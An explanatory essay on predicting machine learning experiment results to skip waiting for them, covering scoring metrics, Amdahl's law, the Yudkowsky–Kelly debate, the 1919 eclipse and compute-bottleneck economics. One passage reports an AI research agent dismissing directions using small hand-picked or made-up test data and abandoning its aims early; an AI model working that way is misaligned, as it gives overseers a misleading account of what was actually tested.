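# Predicting experiment results in advance to avoid waiting for them

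## What skipping an experiment means and why it would save time

Experiment prediction means estimating an experiment's results before it has been run or before it has finished. Researchers do this informally whenever they choose which ideas to test, because the choice depends on some guess about the results. These guesses matter more now that AI systems propose and run machine learning experiments on their own, because ideas now take little effort to produce while experiments still take hours or weeks. A human or AI researcher who could predict results well enough might skip some experiments and save the time they take.

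The time saved depends on how good the predictions are and how much research time is spent waiting for results. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and their results are numbers, so readers first need some vocabulary from that field.

### One small experiment

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the full process of setting them. The training procedure takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. The learning rate controls the size of the shifts, which overshoot if the rate is too large. If it is too small, the run ends before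 the model has learned what it could.

Suppose a researcher trains a model at a learning rate of 0.001 and wonders whether 0.002 would be better. The direct way to find out is to train the model once at each rate, keeping everything else the same, and compare the losses. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. *Depth Memory* (2026), a paper on model design, reports this comparison for a standard model with 400 million parameters. The loss ended at 2.5441 with a rate of 0.001 and at 2.5465 with 0.002, so doubling the rate made the loss worse by 0.0024.

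That difference may be luck. A training run involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, and a number called the seed determines them. Changing the seed slightly changes the result. *Dobb* (2026), which introduces a new training algorithm, ran a 62-million-parameter model at five learning rates with two seeds each, and estimated that chance alone moves the final loss by about 0.003 (one standard deviation). The best rate on its grid was 0.005 with one seed and about 0.0035 with the other. If the 400-million-parameter model is about as noisy, one run at each rate is not enough to tell whether 0.002 is worse than 0.001. Larger differences are easier to distinguish from luck. At a rate of 0.0005, the model in *Depth Memory* ended at a loss of 2.5627, which is 0.0186 worse than the best, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

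Researchers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch and compared their designs by average score on 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The compute, or computer processing, that such an experiment uses is often measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). A single run of Allen-Zhu's largest models, with 8 billion parameters, took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. Because of this cost, Allen-Zhu did not repeat runs with new seeds. Instead, the second run of each design used a different learning rate, so it served as both tuning and a rough check on luck.

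There is much less reason to predict a result that takes five minutes to get than one that takes days. Training the small model for European languages in *MiniLingua* (2025) took about 12 days on 128 GPUs. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, by contrast, an AI agent edits a training program and tests each edit in a run that stops after five minutes. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, according to the blog techntrek (2026).

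### Four ways to skip it

A researcher could "skip" the learning-rate experiment in four ways, which differ in what they save and in what happens when the prediction is wrong.

One way to skip an experiment is to accept its predicted result as final. A researcher would note that 0.002 is slightly worse and carry on as if someone had measured it. This saves the whole run, but an error comes to light only if a later experiment that relies on the prediction goes wrong. A research world model, which predicts the result of a proposed experiment without running it, would let researchers skip many experiments this way. *MLE-World* (2026) describes one that predicts the output of machine learning programs quickly enough to screen many candidates. It also gives a confidence score, so a researcher can still run the programs whose predictions look unreliable.

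Everyone with more ideas than compute already skips experiments by dropping ideas that will probably fail. The errors this causes differ from those of predicting a result to avoid waiting for it. A researcher who tests only the promising ideas soon learns which of them don't work, but gets no result that would reveal that a good idea was wrongly dropped.

Stopping a run early saves only part of the time that skipping it would. A learning curve shows the loss over the course of training, and a researcher who sees the run at 0.002 lagging a quarter of the way through can cancel it and save the other three quarters. The researcher is still predicting the final result, but now with data from the run itself. The prediction is wrong when a run starts slowly and ends well.

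The last way is to replace a large run with a small one. *Dobb* estimates good learning rates for models of 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters without trying several rates at those sizes. It tests rates at four sizes between 62 million and 354 million parameters, fits a formula to the best ones, and extrapolates. By the paper's count, all 33 small runs together used about as many arithmetic operations as one run of the largest model. This method still requires experiments, but not on the model whose results are wanted, and the results can differ between sizes. In *Depth Memory*, a 400-million-parameter model would have correctly predicted the best learning rate for the same design at 1.5 billion parameters, but not the second best. The order from best to worst was 0.001, 0.002, 0.0005 for the smaller model and 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 for the larger one.

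Evidence about one way of skipping an experiment therefore does not apply to the others. For example, a predictor that is far too inaccurate to replace measurements may still be accurate enough to rule out the worst tenth of a list of ideas.

### Scoring a prediction

A researcher can predict the direction of a change's effect (whether it will help or hurt), a ranking of several changes, the size of each effect, or the probability of every possible outcome. Each kind of prediction has its own measure, and a predictor can do well on one and badly on another. This table illustrates the differences with five invented results. Gains are reductions in loss, in thousandths, so positive numbers are improvements.

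| Change | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Stated chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +6 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| B | +2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 70% |
| C | +1 | +5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| D | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 30% |
| E | −4 | −8 | 5 | 5 | 10% |

Accuracy measures how often the predictor gets the direction right. It has the sign right for every change except B, so its accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%, compared with an average of 50% for a coin flip. But B made the loss worse by only 0.001, which is well within the seed noise in *Dobb*, so the prediction might have been right with another seed. Very small effects also lower accuracy in real predictions. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI models could predict the effects of 269 ideas for improving or worsening machine learning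 programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and every model's accuracy rose when the researchers left out ideas with very small effects.

The usual measure for rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly right). If d is the difference between the predicted and actual rank of each change, and n is the number of changes, the score is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)). Only B and C are out of place, by one rank each, so the sum is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The score depends only on the order of the changes, so it would still be 0.9 if E had made the loss worse by 80 thousandths instead of 8.

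R², the squared correlation, does take the size of the gains into account. Both columns of gains in the table average zero, so R² can be calculated without subtracting the means. The products of the predicted and actual gains add up to 18 − 2 + 5 + 4 + 32 = 57. The squared predictions add up to 34 and the squared actual gains to 130. R² is then 57² / (34 × 130), or about 0.74, which can be read as the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. Halving every prediction would leave R² unchanged, so it can't show whether a predictor overestimates or underestimates the size of every gain by the same factor.

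Bansal and colleagues also fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. For the invented predictor in the table, the slope of this line is 57/130, or 0.44. For Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61 and R² was 0.49, and they concluded that the model underestimates how much ideas change the score. But a forecaster who is unsure should predict something closer to the average, and this alone pushes the slope below 1. A line fitted the other way, to the actual changes as a function of the predicted ones, shows how large the real change is on average when the model predicts a given change. Its slope is R² divided by the first slope, 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. So the real changes were on average somewhat smaller than Opus 5.5 predicted, even though it underestimated the changes that turned out to be large. The invented predictor's changes are too small by either measure, since its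 reverse slope is 57/34, or 1.7.

Opus 5.5's predictions have an R² of 0.49, which makes them a mediocre replacement for measurement but more useful for choosing which experiments to run. Bansal and colleagues point out that, if predictions and outcomes follow a simple bell-curve model, the idea a predictor ranks highest will on average achieve √R² of the truly best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, that is 70%.

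The choice of quantity to predict also matters. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instructs its predicting model to estimate the median gain of a single run, and explicitly not an average over seeds. A single run's result depends partly on chance, so even someone who knew the true average would miss by a little each time. Researchers call this unavoidable error the noise floor.

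Predictions stated as probabilities can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the predictions come true. If a predictor is calibrated, about 70% of the changes to which it gives a 70% chance of helping will help. Five forecasts are far too few to check this, but the Brier score can be computed for any number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the change helped and 0 if it did not. For the table, the score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.152. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Most of the penalty comes from B, where the predictor was fairly confident and wrong. A full probability distribution covers every possible gain, and it can be scored by breaking it into yes-or-no questions (will the gain exceed 0.002? will it exceed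 0.005?) and averaging their Brier scores. This is the most demanding kind of prediction and also the most useful for skipping, because it lets a researcher run the doubtful experiments and leave out the rest.

### How much time there is to save

The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) argued that machines with many processors would speed up programs less than hoped. Around 40% of the instructions in typical programs were for bookkeeping that apparently had to happen in sequence. Amdahl reasoned that even if that share were halved, the bookkeeping alone would limit the speedup to between five and seven times, however many processors worked on the rest. The general rule, now called Amdahl's law, is that if a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

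The AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described six kinds of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying the work of others. Thinking faster shortens most of these, but it does not make a training run finish sooner.

Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up 60% of a project and thinking takes up the rest. These figures are illustrative, not measured. A researcher who thinks ten times faster then finishes the project 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56, times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking raises the speed-up only to 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, so a ten-month project still takes six months. If the infinitely fast thinker can also skip half the waiting, the speed-up is 1 / 0.3, or 3.3, and the project takes three months. Skipping half the waiting without thinking faster gives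 a speed-up of 1 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 1.43.

The argument depends less on the 60% figure than it seems to. Once thinking takes no time, only waiting remains, so halving the wait doubles the speed whatever share of the project waiting originally took. The speedup over the original project rises from 3.3 to 6.7 times if that share was 30%, and from 1.1 to 2.2 times if it was 90%. Researchers who think fastest therefore gain the most from prediction, because waiting takes up more of their time.

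The calculation favors prediction in some respects. It assumes that skipping an experiment never leads to a wrong conclusion, and that skipping half the experiments removes half the waiting, which is false if the predictable experiments are mostly the short ones. It also counts only time that holds up the next step. People do other work during a run, and with more computers they can run several experiments at once. Extra computers only partly reduce the waiting, though. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note in *TasteVal*, a test of skill in designing experiments, that a bigger cluster allows more experiments per round, while more time allows more rounds of learning from the results. Prediction would have to shorten this serial time, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

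### Three views

The first view, set out in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, is that a good enough thinker could skip most experiments, because earlier observations often already contain the answer and hard thought can find quicker tests for much of the rest. The second view is that thinking cannot replace experimental results or shorten the wait for them. This fits the interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), where most of the researchers named the run time of experiments as the main constraint. The third view, which Bansal and colleagues hold about current AI models, is that predictions help to decide which experiments to run first but cannot yet replace running them.

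These views differ on how accurate and well calibrated predictions are today, and on whether more thinking can make up for missing data. They also differ on how well the early part of a run, or a much smaller run, predicts the full one. Chance limits how accurate any prediction can be, so it matters how close predictions already are to that limit. It also matters how often a finding surprises everyone in the field. Whether acting on a prediction is worthwhile depends on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to be with the result than without it.

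## The case that a better thinker could skip most experiments

The view that thought can replace most experiments comes chiefly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers whose book warns that superhuman AI would be catastrophic. They argue on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, that "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results", in response to the objection that even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for experiments.

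The argument is that existing observations contain the answers to many open questions, but people extract only a small part of what those observations imply. A better reasoner would extract more and would therefore need fewer new tests. In earlier essays, Yudkowsky had defended the claim that people use evidence inefficiently. In *Faster Than Science*, on the website Read the Sequences, he says academic science processes evidence very inefficiently, because whenever scientists change their minds for a bad reason, such as following the crowd, it takes extra evidence to change them back.

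The same essay argues that scientists must often be nearly right before they test anything. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that a hypothesis is true. Suppose the right equation is one of about 4 billion (2³²) equally likely candidates. Raising its probability to 10% takes about 29 bits, and going from 10% to 90% takes only about 6 more. So a scientist with good reason to single out one equation for testing already has, from existing data, most of the evidence needed to be confident in it. Yudkowsky applied this argument to Albert Einstein in *Einstein's Arrogance*. As he restates it in *Einstein's Speed*, also on Read the Sequences, Einstein needed so much evidence just to think of the right theory of gravity that only a little more would have justified near-certainty.

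But existing data may not be able to supply those last few bits. If two theories fit every past observation equally well, further analysis of those observations won't change the odds between them. Choosing between them may require a new measurement, even if very little evidence is needed.

Yudkowsky makes his boldest claim about old data in *That Alien Message*, a short story in which humanity works out the physics of another universe from a few images sent by slow-witted aliens. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for us. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. The computational physicist titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, pointing out that the frames would show the apple accelerating but not why. The camera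 might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Filming two apples would not reveal that masses attract each other, because by titotal's figures a gentle breeze pushes an apple about ten billion times as hard as another apple half a metre away pulls it. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction, but he used a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from the wind.

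Yudkowsky has a partial defence, since he wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. That may be true, but to skip an experiment, a researcher also has to know which of the theories under consideration is right.

### Six ways round an experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to avoid a slow test, and only one relies on thinking harder and realising that earlier observations already contain the answer. They compare this to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. A simulator can stand in for a robot because it was built using earlier measurements and can run faster than the robot moves. Simulation helps less in machine learning, where the experiment is already a computation. Simulating a training run in full would take as long as the run itself, so saving time requires a shortcut.

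Four of the other ways still involve testing. A researcher can look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or build equipment that speeds testing up. Their example is a bacterium engineered to make every drug on a list, so that a laboratory needn't synthesise each one separately. A researcher can also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and pool the results, or test several things in one experiment and separate the effects afterwards. For example, a machine learning researcher could vary the learning rate, the data and the model's design together over a few runs, then estimate the effect of each statistically. That might take fewer runs than testing each change separately, but the researcher would still have to wait for them.

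The last way is to build something that will work whichever of the ten best guesses is true, so that the answer isn't needed yet. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the engineers of the first GPS satellites did this with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. They could launch before anyone had settled which was right, and the launch then served as the test, because only one clock would keep the right time. Covering every possibility is also practical only when it is less of a burden than waiting.

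Their historical example, the Human Genome Project, also concerns faster experiments. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using improved methods rather than working out the genome by reasoning alone.

Space probes support the argument better. Software engineers test constantly because testing is easy, but people who build probes think very carefully before launch because they can't easily fix a probe afterward. So people can replace some testing with thought when they have to. But probe builders rely on physics that earlier experiments established, and they pack in as many instruments as they can because they don't know what the probe will find.

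### What physicists knew before the 1919 eclipse

The 1919 test of general relativity is the main example of an experiment that thought made unnecessary. Einstein completed the theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in November 1915. It predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers could check this only during a total eclipse, when stars near the Sun become visible, and two British expeditions organised by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington did so in May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this test took eight years to arrive, but that the wait did not block any real progress because older data had already shown the theory to be right.

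The older data concerned Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves slowly around its orbit. Newton's theory left about 45 arcseconds per century of this motion unexplained, give or take 5. General relativity accounts for 43, as *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) recounts. *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) points out that the theory had no adjustable quantities, so Einstein could not have tuned it to get this number. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that the match was strong evidence even though the observations were old. They regard the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. Theorists also did not wait for the eclipse before working with the theory. Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution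 of Einstein's equations in January 1916.

Einstein also had more to guide him than Mercury's orbit. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) lists the requirements he set for the theory. It had to agree with Newton's for weak gravity and slow-moving matter, conserve energy and momentum, treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent, and extend the principle of relativity to accelerating observers. Yudkowsky says in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein learned from the known laws of physics what such laws are like, and then worked out the next one. As far as Yudkowsky knows, Einstein used Mercury only to check his final answer, and reasoned for years "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence".

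Einstein had already tried Mercury in 1913, when he and his friend Michele Besso calculated its orbit from a draft of the theory. Janssen and Renn report that the draft explained only 18 of the missing 45 arcseconds, a shortfall more than five times the uncertainty in the observations. Einstein told nobody and went on developing the draft. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, since a partial explanation was disappointing but did not refute the theory. He gave up the draft only in late 1915, and then named the 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons. No new experiment corrected him, and to that extent Yudkowsky's account holds, but he was wrong for more than two years while his notes already contained evidence against his theory.

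Einstein was also sure of his draft theory. In a March 1914 letter to a friend, published by the Einstein Papers Project, he wrote that he would "no longer doubt the correctness of the whole system", whether or not the coming eclipse observation succeeded. That August the astronomer Erwin Freundlich was in the Crimea to photograph the eclipse when war broke out, and the Russians interned him. Einstein's prediction at the time was only half the true value (Rüdiger 2026, *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses*), so anyone who had accepted it in place of a measurement would have been wrong.

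This also weakens the claim that the wait did no harm. The eight years are counted from 1911, when Einstein first proposed the eclipse test, but his 1911 prediction was wrong. Only three and a half years passed between the finished theory and the test. Astronomers also tried to measure the bending in 1912 and 1914, and a clear result from either eclipse would have exposed the error before Einstein found it himself.

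By 1918 Einstein had the right theory, but not all the existing evidence favoured it. General relativity also predicts that the Sun's gravity slightly reddens its light, and two astronomers who had looked for this effect, Charles St. John and John Evershed, seemed sure it wasn't there. Eddington was one of the theory's few firm supporters among astronomers, yet in December 1918 he called their finding "rather a severe blow", as Kennefick (2007) reports in *Not Only Because of Theory*. He hoped a rival theory by Hermann Weyl might avoid this problem. Mercury's orbit also had other explanations, though Einstein dismissed them. A careful reasoner who wanted to skip the eclipse would have had to trust the evidence from Mercury and reject the evidence from sunlight.

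The eclipse could distinguish three predictions: no bending, 0.87 arcseconds (the value if gravity pulls on light but space is not curved) and Einstein's 1.75. The best telescope, at Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98 with an uncertainty of 0.18, according to Crispino and Kennefick (2019), in *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*. This result differs from 0.87 by about six times the uncertainty, but from 1.75 by only 1.3 times the uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the agreement when they write that the result "accorded precisely" with the theory. Yudkowsky understates it in an earlier essay, where he attributes the favourable result essentially to luck. When astronomers remeasured the Sobral photographs in the late 1970s, they got 1.90 with an uncertainty of 0.11. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody note, however, that Dyson did not rule out a hidden error until the eclipse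 of 1922 gave a similar answer.

Measurements can also be wrong. Freundlich finally photographed an eclipse in 1929 and measured 30% more bending of light than Einstein had predicted, which he and his colleagues declared incompatible with the theory. St. John later withdrew his conclusion about the reddening of sunlight. Both times, people who trusted the theory over the measurement were right, although people who trusted the theory in 1914 would have been wrong.

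### Knowing which predictions to trust

General relativity is a favourable example because people chose it after it had succeeded. Yudkowsky admits this in *Einstein's Speed*, where he writes that history remembers whoever reached the truth first and that readers should not forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. He replies that luck can't explain Einstein's success, because there are far too many possible theories to find the right one by chance and Einstein "won several times in a row".

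This is a good reply to the charge of pure luck, but it covers only the theories that Einstein kept. He got wrong values for Mercury and for the bending of light before he got the right ones. Someone deciding whether to skip an experiment has to judge the prediction in advance, and Einstein's confidence would not have helped, because he was as sure of the draft theory as of the finished one.

The best-known story about that confidence has a similar weakness. Asked what he would have said if the eclipse had gone against him, Einstein supposedly replied that he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. According to Crispino and Kennefick, he made the remark just after a telegram brought him favourable early results. The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 9* says that his confidence impressed many people who knew him, but also that he badly wanted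 the test and insisted that observations could disprove his theory.

Yudkowsky responds to the objection that many theories fit the same data by arguing that they are not equally plausible. He imagines a world in which physicists explain Mercury's orbit with an arbitrary correction to Newton's law of gravity, add more corrections as new measurements come in, and then discover one simple law that accounts for all the measurements. They would insist that nobody could have found the law from Mercury's orbit alone, but Einstein's success suggests that they would be wrong. This argument is persuasive for fundamental physics, where a few simple laws explain a great deal. It is less clear that the results of training runs follow such simple laws, since they have often surprised experts. Experiments on AI models could test whether much longer reasoning would find such laws.

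Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point behind Amdahl's law, that minds a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky advises gathering all the evidence one can and relying on pure thought only when experiments are too costly or dangerous. He and Soares expect the need for data to slow AI much less than people assume, but they don't estimate how much waiting would remain.

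## The case that results have to be waited for

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that science would still involve a great deal of waiting even with a smarter-than-human AI. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He predicts that not much will happen the day after such an AI appears. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, he argues, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Getting the data takes experiments on living things, which run for days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. Until those experiments finish, the AI would have "thoughts but not results". Kelly expects such an AI to speed up science, but not to make discoveries instantly.

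The essay combines three claims that people often conflate. The first is that some results are unpredictable because nothing known so far implies them. The second is that a researcher may predict a result correctly but can't rely on the prediction until a test confirms it. The third is that even if researchers could safely skip every predictable experiment, the remaining ones would still take up most of the time. An argument against one claim may not address the others. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, argue mainly against the first and concede part of the third.

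### Results that nobody could predict

Kelly goes too far in writing that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new". Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before a collider detected it. They couldn't be sure the prediction was correct until then, so colliders are a better example of predictions that need testing than of results that nobody can predict. Ageing is a stronger example of such results, because biologists have no short list of laws from which to derive what a cell will do.

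Some data come only from using a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades. They think AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as Narayanan puts it in slides published by the World Bank. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so a system that improved itself would not remove them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) repeated the argument in May, citing the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. These are good reasons to expect a slow effect on the economy, but they matter much less to a laboratory that trains models on its own computers, because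 it can measure the loss without waiting for anyone to adopt anything.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument about machine learning. His April 2025 Interconnects article, *State of play of AI progress*, replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and makes it at least a hundred times faster, even counting the time experiments take. Lambert objects that researchers make progress by poking around in data, building intuitions and launching large runs on a hunch. In what he calls "a lucky find", a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made his team's Tülu 3 model better at mathematics and reasoning.

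Lambert's team did not foresee the result in this example, but a better predictor might have. A reader commented under the post that *AI 2027* assumes AI systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. One lucky find is not enough to show whether anyone can build such systems soon.

### Predictions that nobody could trust

Kelly accepts that scientists can simulate an atom or a cell and run the simulation faster than the real thing. But they still have to test the simulation against real atoms and cells, and those tests can't be sped up. This is a fair point, but they don't have to repeat the tests for every prediction. Once a simulator has been right about a hundred drugs, a chemist has some reason to trust it about a similar one.

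Researchers also need results to improve their later predictions. Kelly now puts more weight on this kind of learning. In The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition*, from early 2026, he grants that AI has far more book knowledge than people, but he thinks it has a poor grasp of the physical world and does not learn from its mistakes on the job. In The Technium's *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, he guesses that human insight comes from many rounds of trying and learning. If so, a researcher who skips every predictable experiment gives up some of that learning.

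A prediction may also be about the wrong quantity. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert accepts that AI agents will take over routine work such as lowering a model's loss. But he points to a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that users find more productive. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which models users will find more productive.

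*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well AI agents judge their own results. For each of two unpublished machine learning papers, the researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days to answer it, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for GPUs. They then asked the people who had written each paper to review the agent's version. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

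The agent finished with hours to spare and more than half the model budget unspent, so waiting was not what held it back. It proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, then ruled them out with tests on small datasets that it had picked by hand or made up. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. In effect, it trusted small tests instead of running the experiment that would have answered the question. This evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. A repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way, though stronger models have come out since.

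### The experiments that remain

Even if researchers could trust their predictions and skip many experiments, they would still have to run the others, and some of those would have to wait for earlier results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a chain of dependent steps.

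Trammell mentions that the factory would benefit from a simulator of the production line accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. A good research world model would do the same for training runs. The amount of serial time that remains therefore depends partly on how good predictions become. Trammell expects better tools to keep raising the limit, but says that hardly anyone has studied how fast.

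In interviews that Forethought published in March 2025, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI progress would be if 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have the same skills as the original but think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much thinking. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. They guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. They also estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if the experiments were better designed.

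| Researcher | Progress that normally takes | Would take | Speed-up of experiments from better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 15% |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5–2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 2–4 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2–5 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 10–15% |

The researchers' most useful disagreement was about how much could be gained by choosing experiments better. One said that choosing almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another held that the skill has an upper limit because experimental data are noisy, and that past experiments are a limited guide to what to try next. But another thought that a few experiments probably provide most of the value, so better choosers could gain a lot by picking more of those. Researcher 5 expected very fast progress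 but little gain from better experiment design, and so must have expected most of the speed-up to come from elsewhere.

The point about noise is right, since chance differences between runs can hide small effects, but noise also makes a single experiment's result less informative. When two options differ by that little, a researcher may do better to pick one and move on than to wait for a run that can't tell them apart.

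Five people are too few to settle anything, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. The interviews were also held in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. A bigger problem here is that the imagined copies think faster than people but are no more skilled. The researchers therefore estimated what more thinking would achieve, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about better thinking.

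### Whether progress has a ceiling

Economists have a more precise version of the argument. Tom Davidson explains it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) before disputing it. It uses a standard formula called the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which gives the output that two inputs produce together:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

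Here Y is the pace of AI progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking, α is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

We can find the ceiling by setting K to 1 and α to 0.5 and letting L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero, which leaves Y = 0.5^(1/ρ). Epoch AI had suggested a ρ of −0.4, taken from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), so unlimited thinking would make progress only about 5.7 times as fast. The ceiling is 32 if ρ is −0.2, and there is no ceiling if ρ is zero.

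When ρ is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, where α is the share of time spent waiting. More thinking then does not shorten the wait. Values closer to zero mean that thinking can partly make up for missing compute, for example by identifying experiments that don't need to be run. So the better predictions can replace experiments, the closer ρ should be to zero.

The researchers' guesses in the interviews don't narrow down ρ much, because they cover nearly the whole range in dispute. If thinking increases 900-fold and compute stays the same, a doubling of progress implies a ρ of about −1, and a 20-fold speed-up implies about −0.07. This comparison is rough, because the formula treats thirty slow thinkers the same as one fast one.

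Davidson doubts that the ceiling is low. Economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. Studies over longer periods also tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, which fast-thinking AI systems might do in days. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median one.

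Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute, and that more efficient algorithms let the same computers run more of them. A sceptic could answer that only experiments nearly as large as the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't add to those. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of compute, but progress has not slowed.

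Finally, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because plentiful thinking could be used to design better experiments, run them at smaller scales and stop the bad ones early, among other things. He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

The objection to extrapolating from factories is convincing, but it shows only that the ceiling is unknown, not that it is high. Davidson's range rests largely on his judgement of what better design, smaller runs and early stopping could achieve. All three rely on predicting results, so his argument for a high ceiling depends on how accurate those predictions are. He is cautious about the conclusion himself, giving a 10–40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year.

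Data from AI companies have not settled the matter either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted the formula to figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Thinking appeared to replace compute easily when they counted compute as the other input, but when they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, thinking and experiments appeared to be strong complements. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much a laboratory can learn about its largest models from smaller ones.

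## The case that prediction improves the choice of experiments but does not replace them

Better predictions can save time even if researchers still check every important result, because many of the experiments they wait for turn out to be useless. Suppose one idea in ten improves a model and each test takes four hours. A researcher who picks ideas at random needs ten tests on average, or 40 hours, to find a good one. If better predictions raise the success rate to one in five, the search takes 20 hours on average. With perfect predictions, the researcher would pick a good idea the first time but still spend four hours confirming it. Prediction can therefore make this search at most ten times as fast. Someone who holds this view can agree with Kelly that results need confirming and still expect most of the waiting to disappear.

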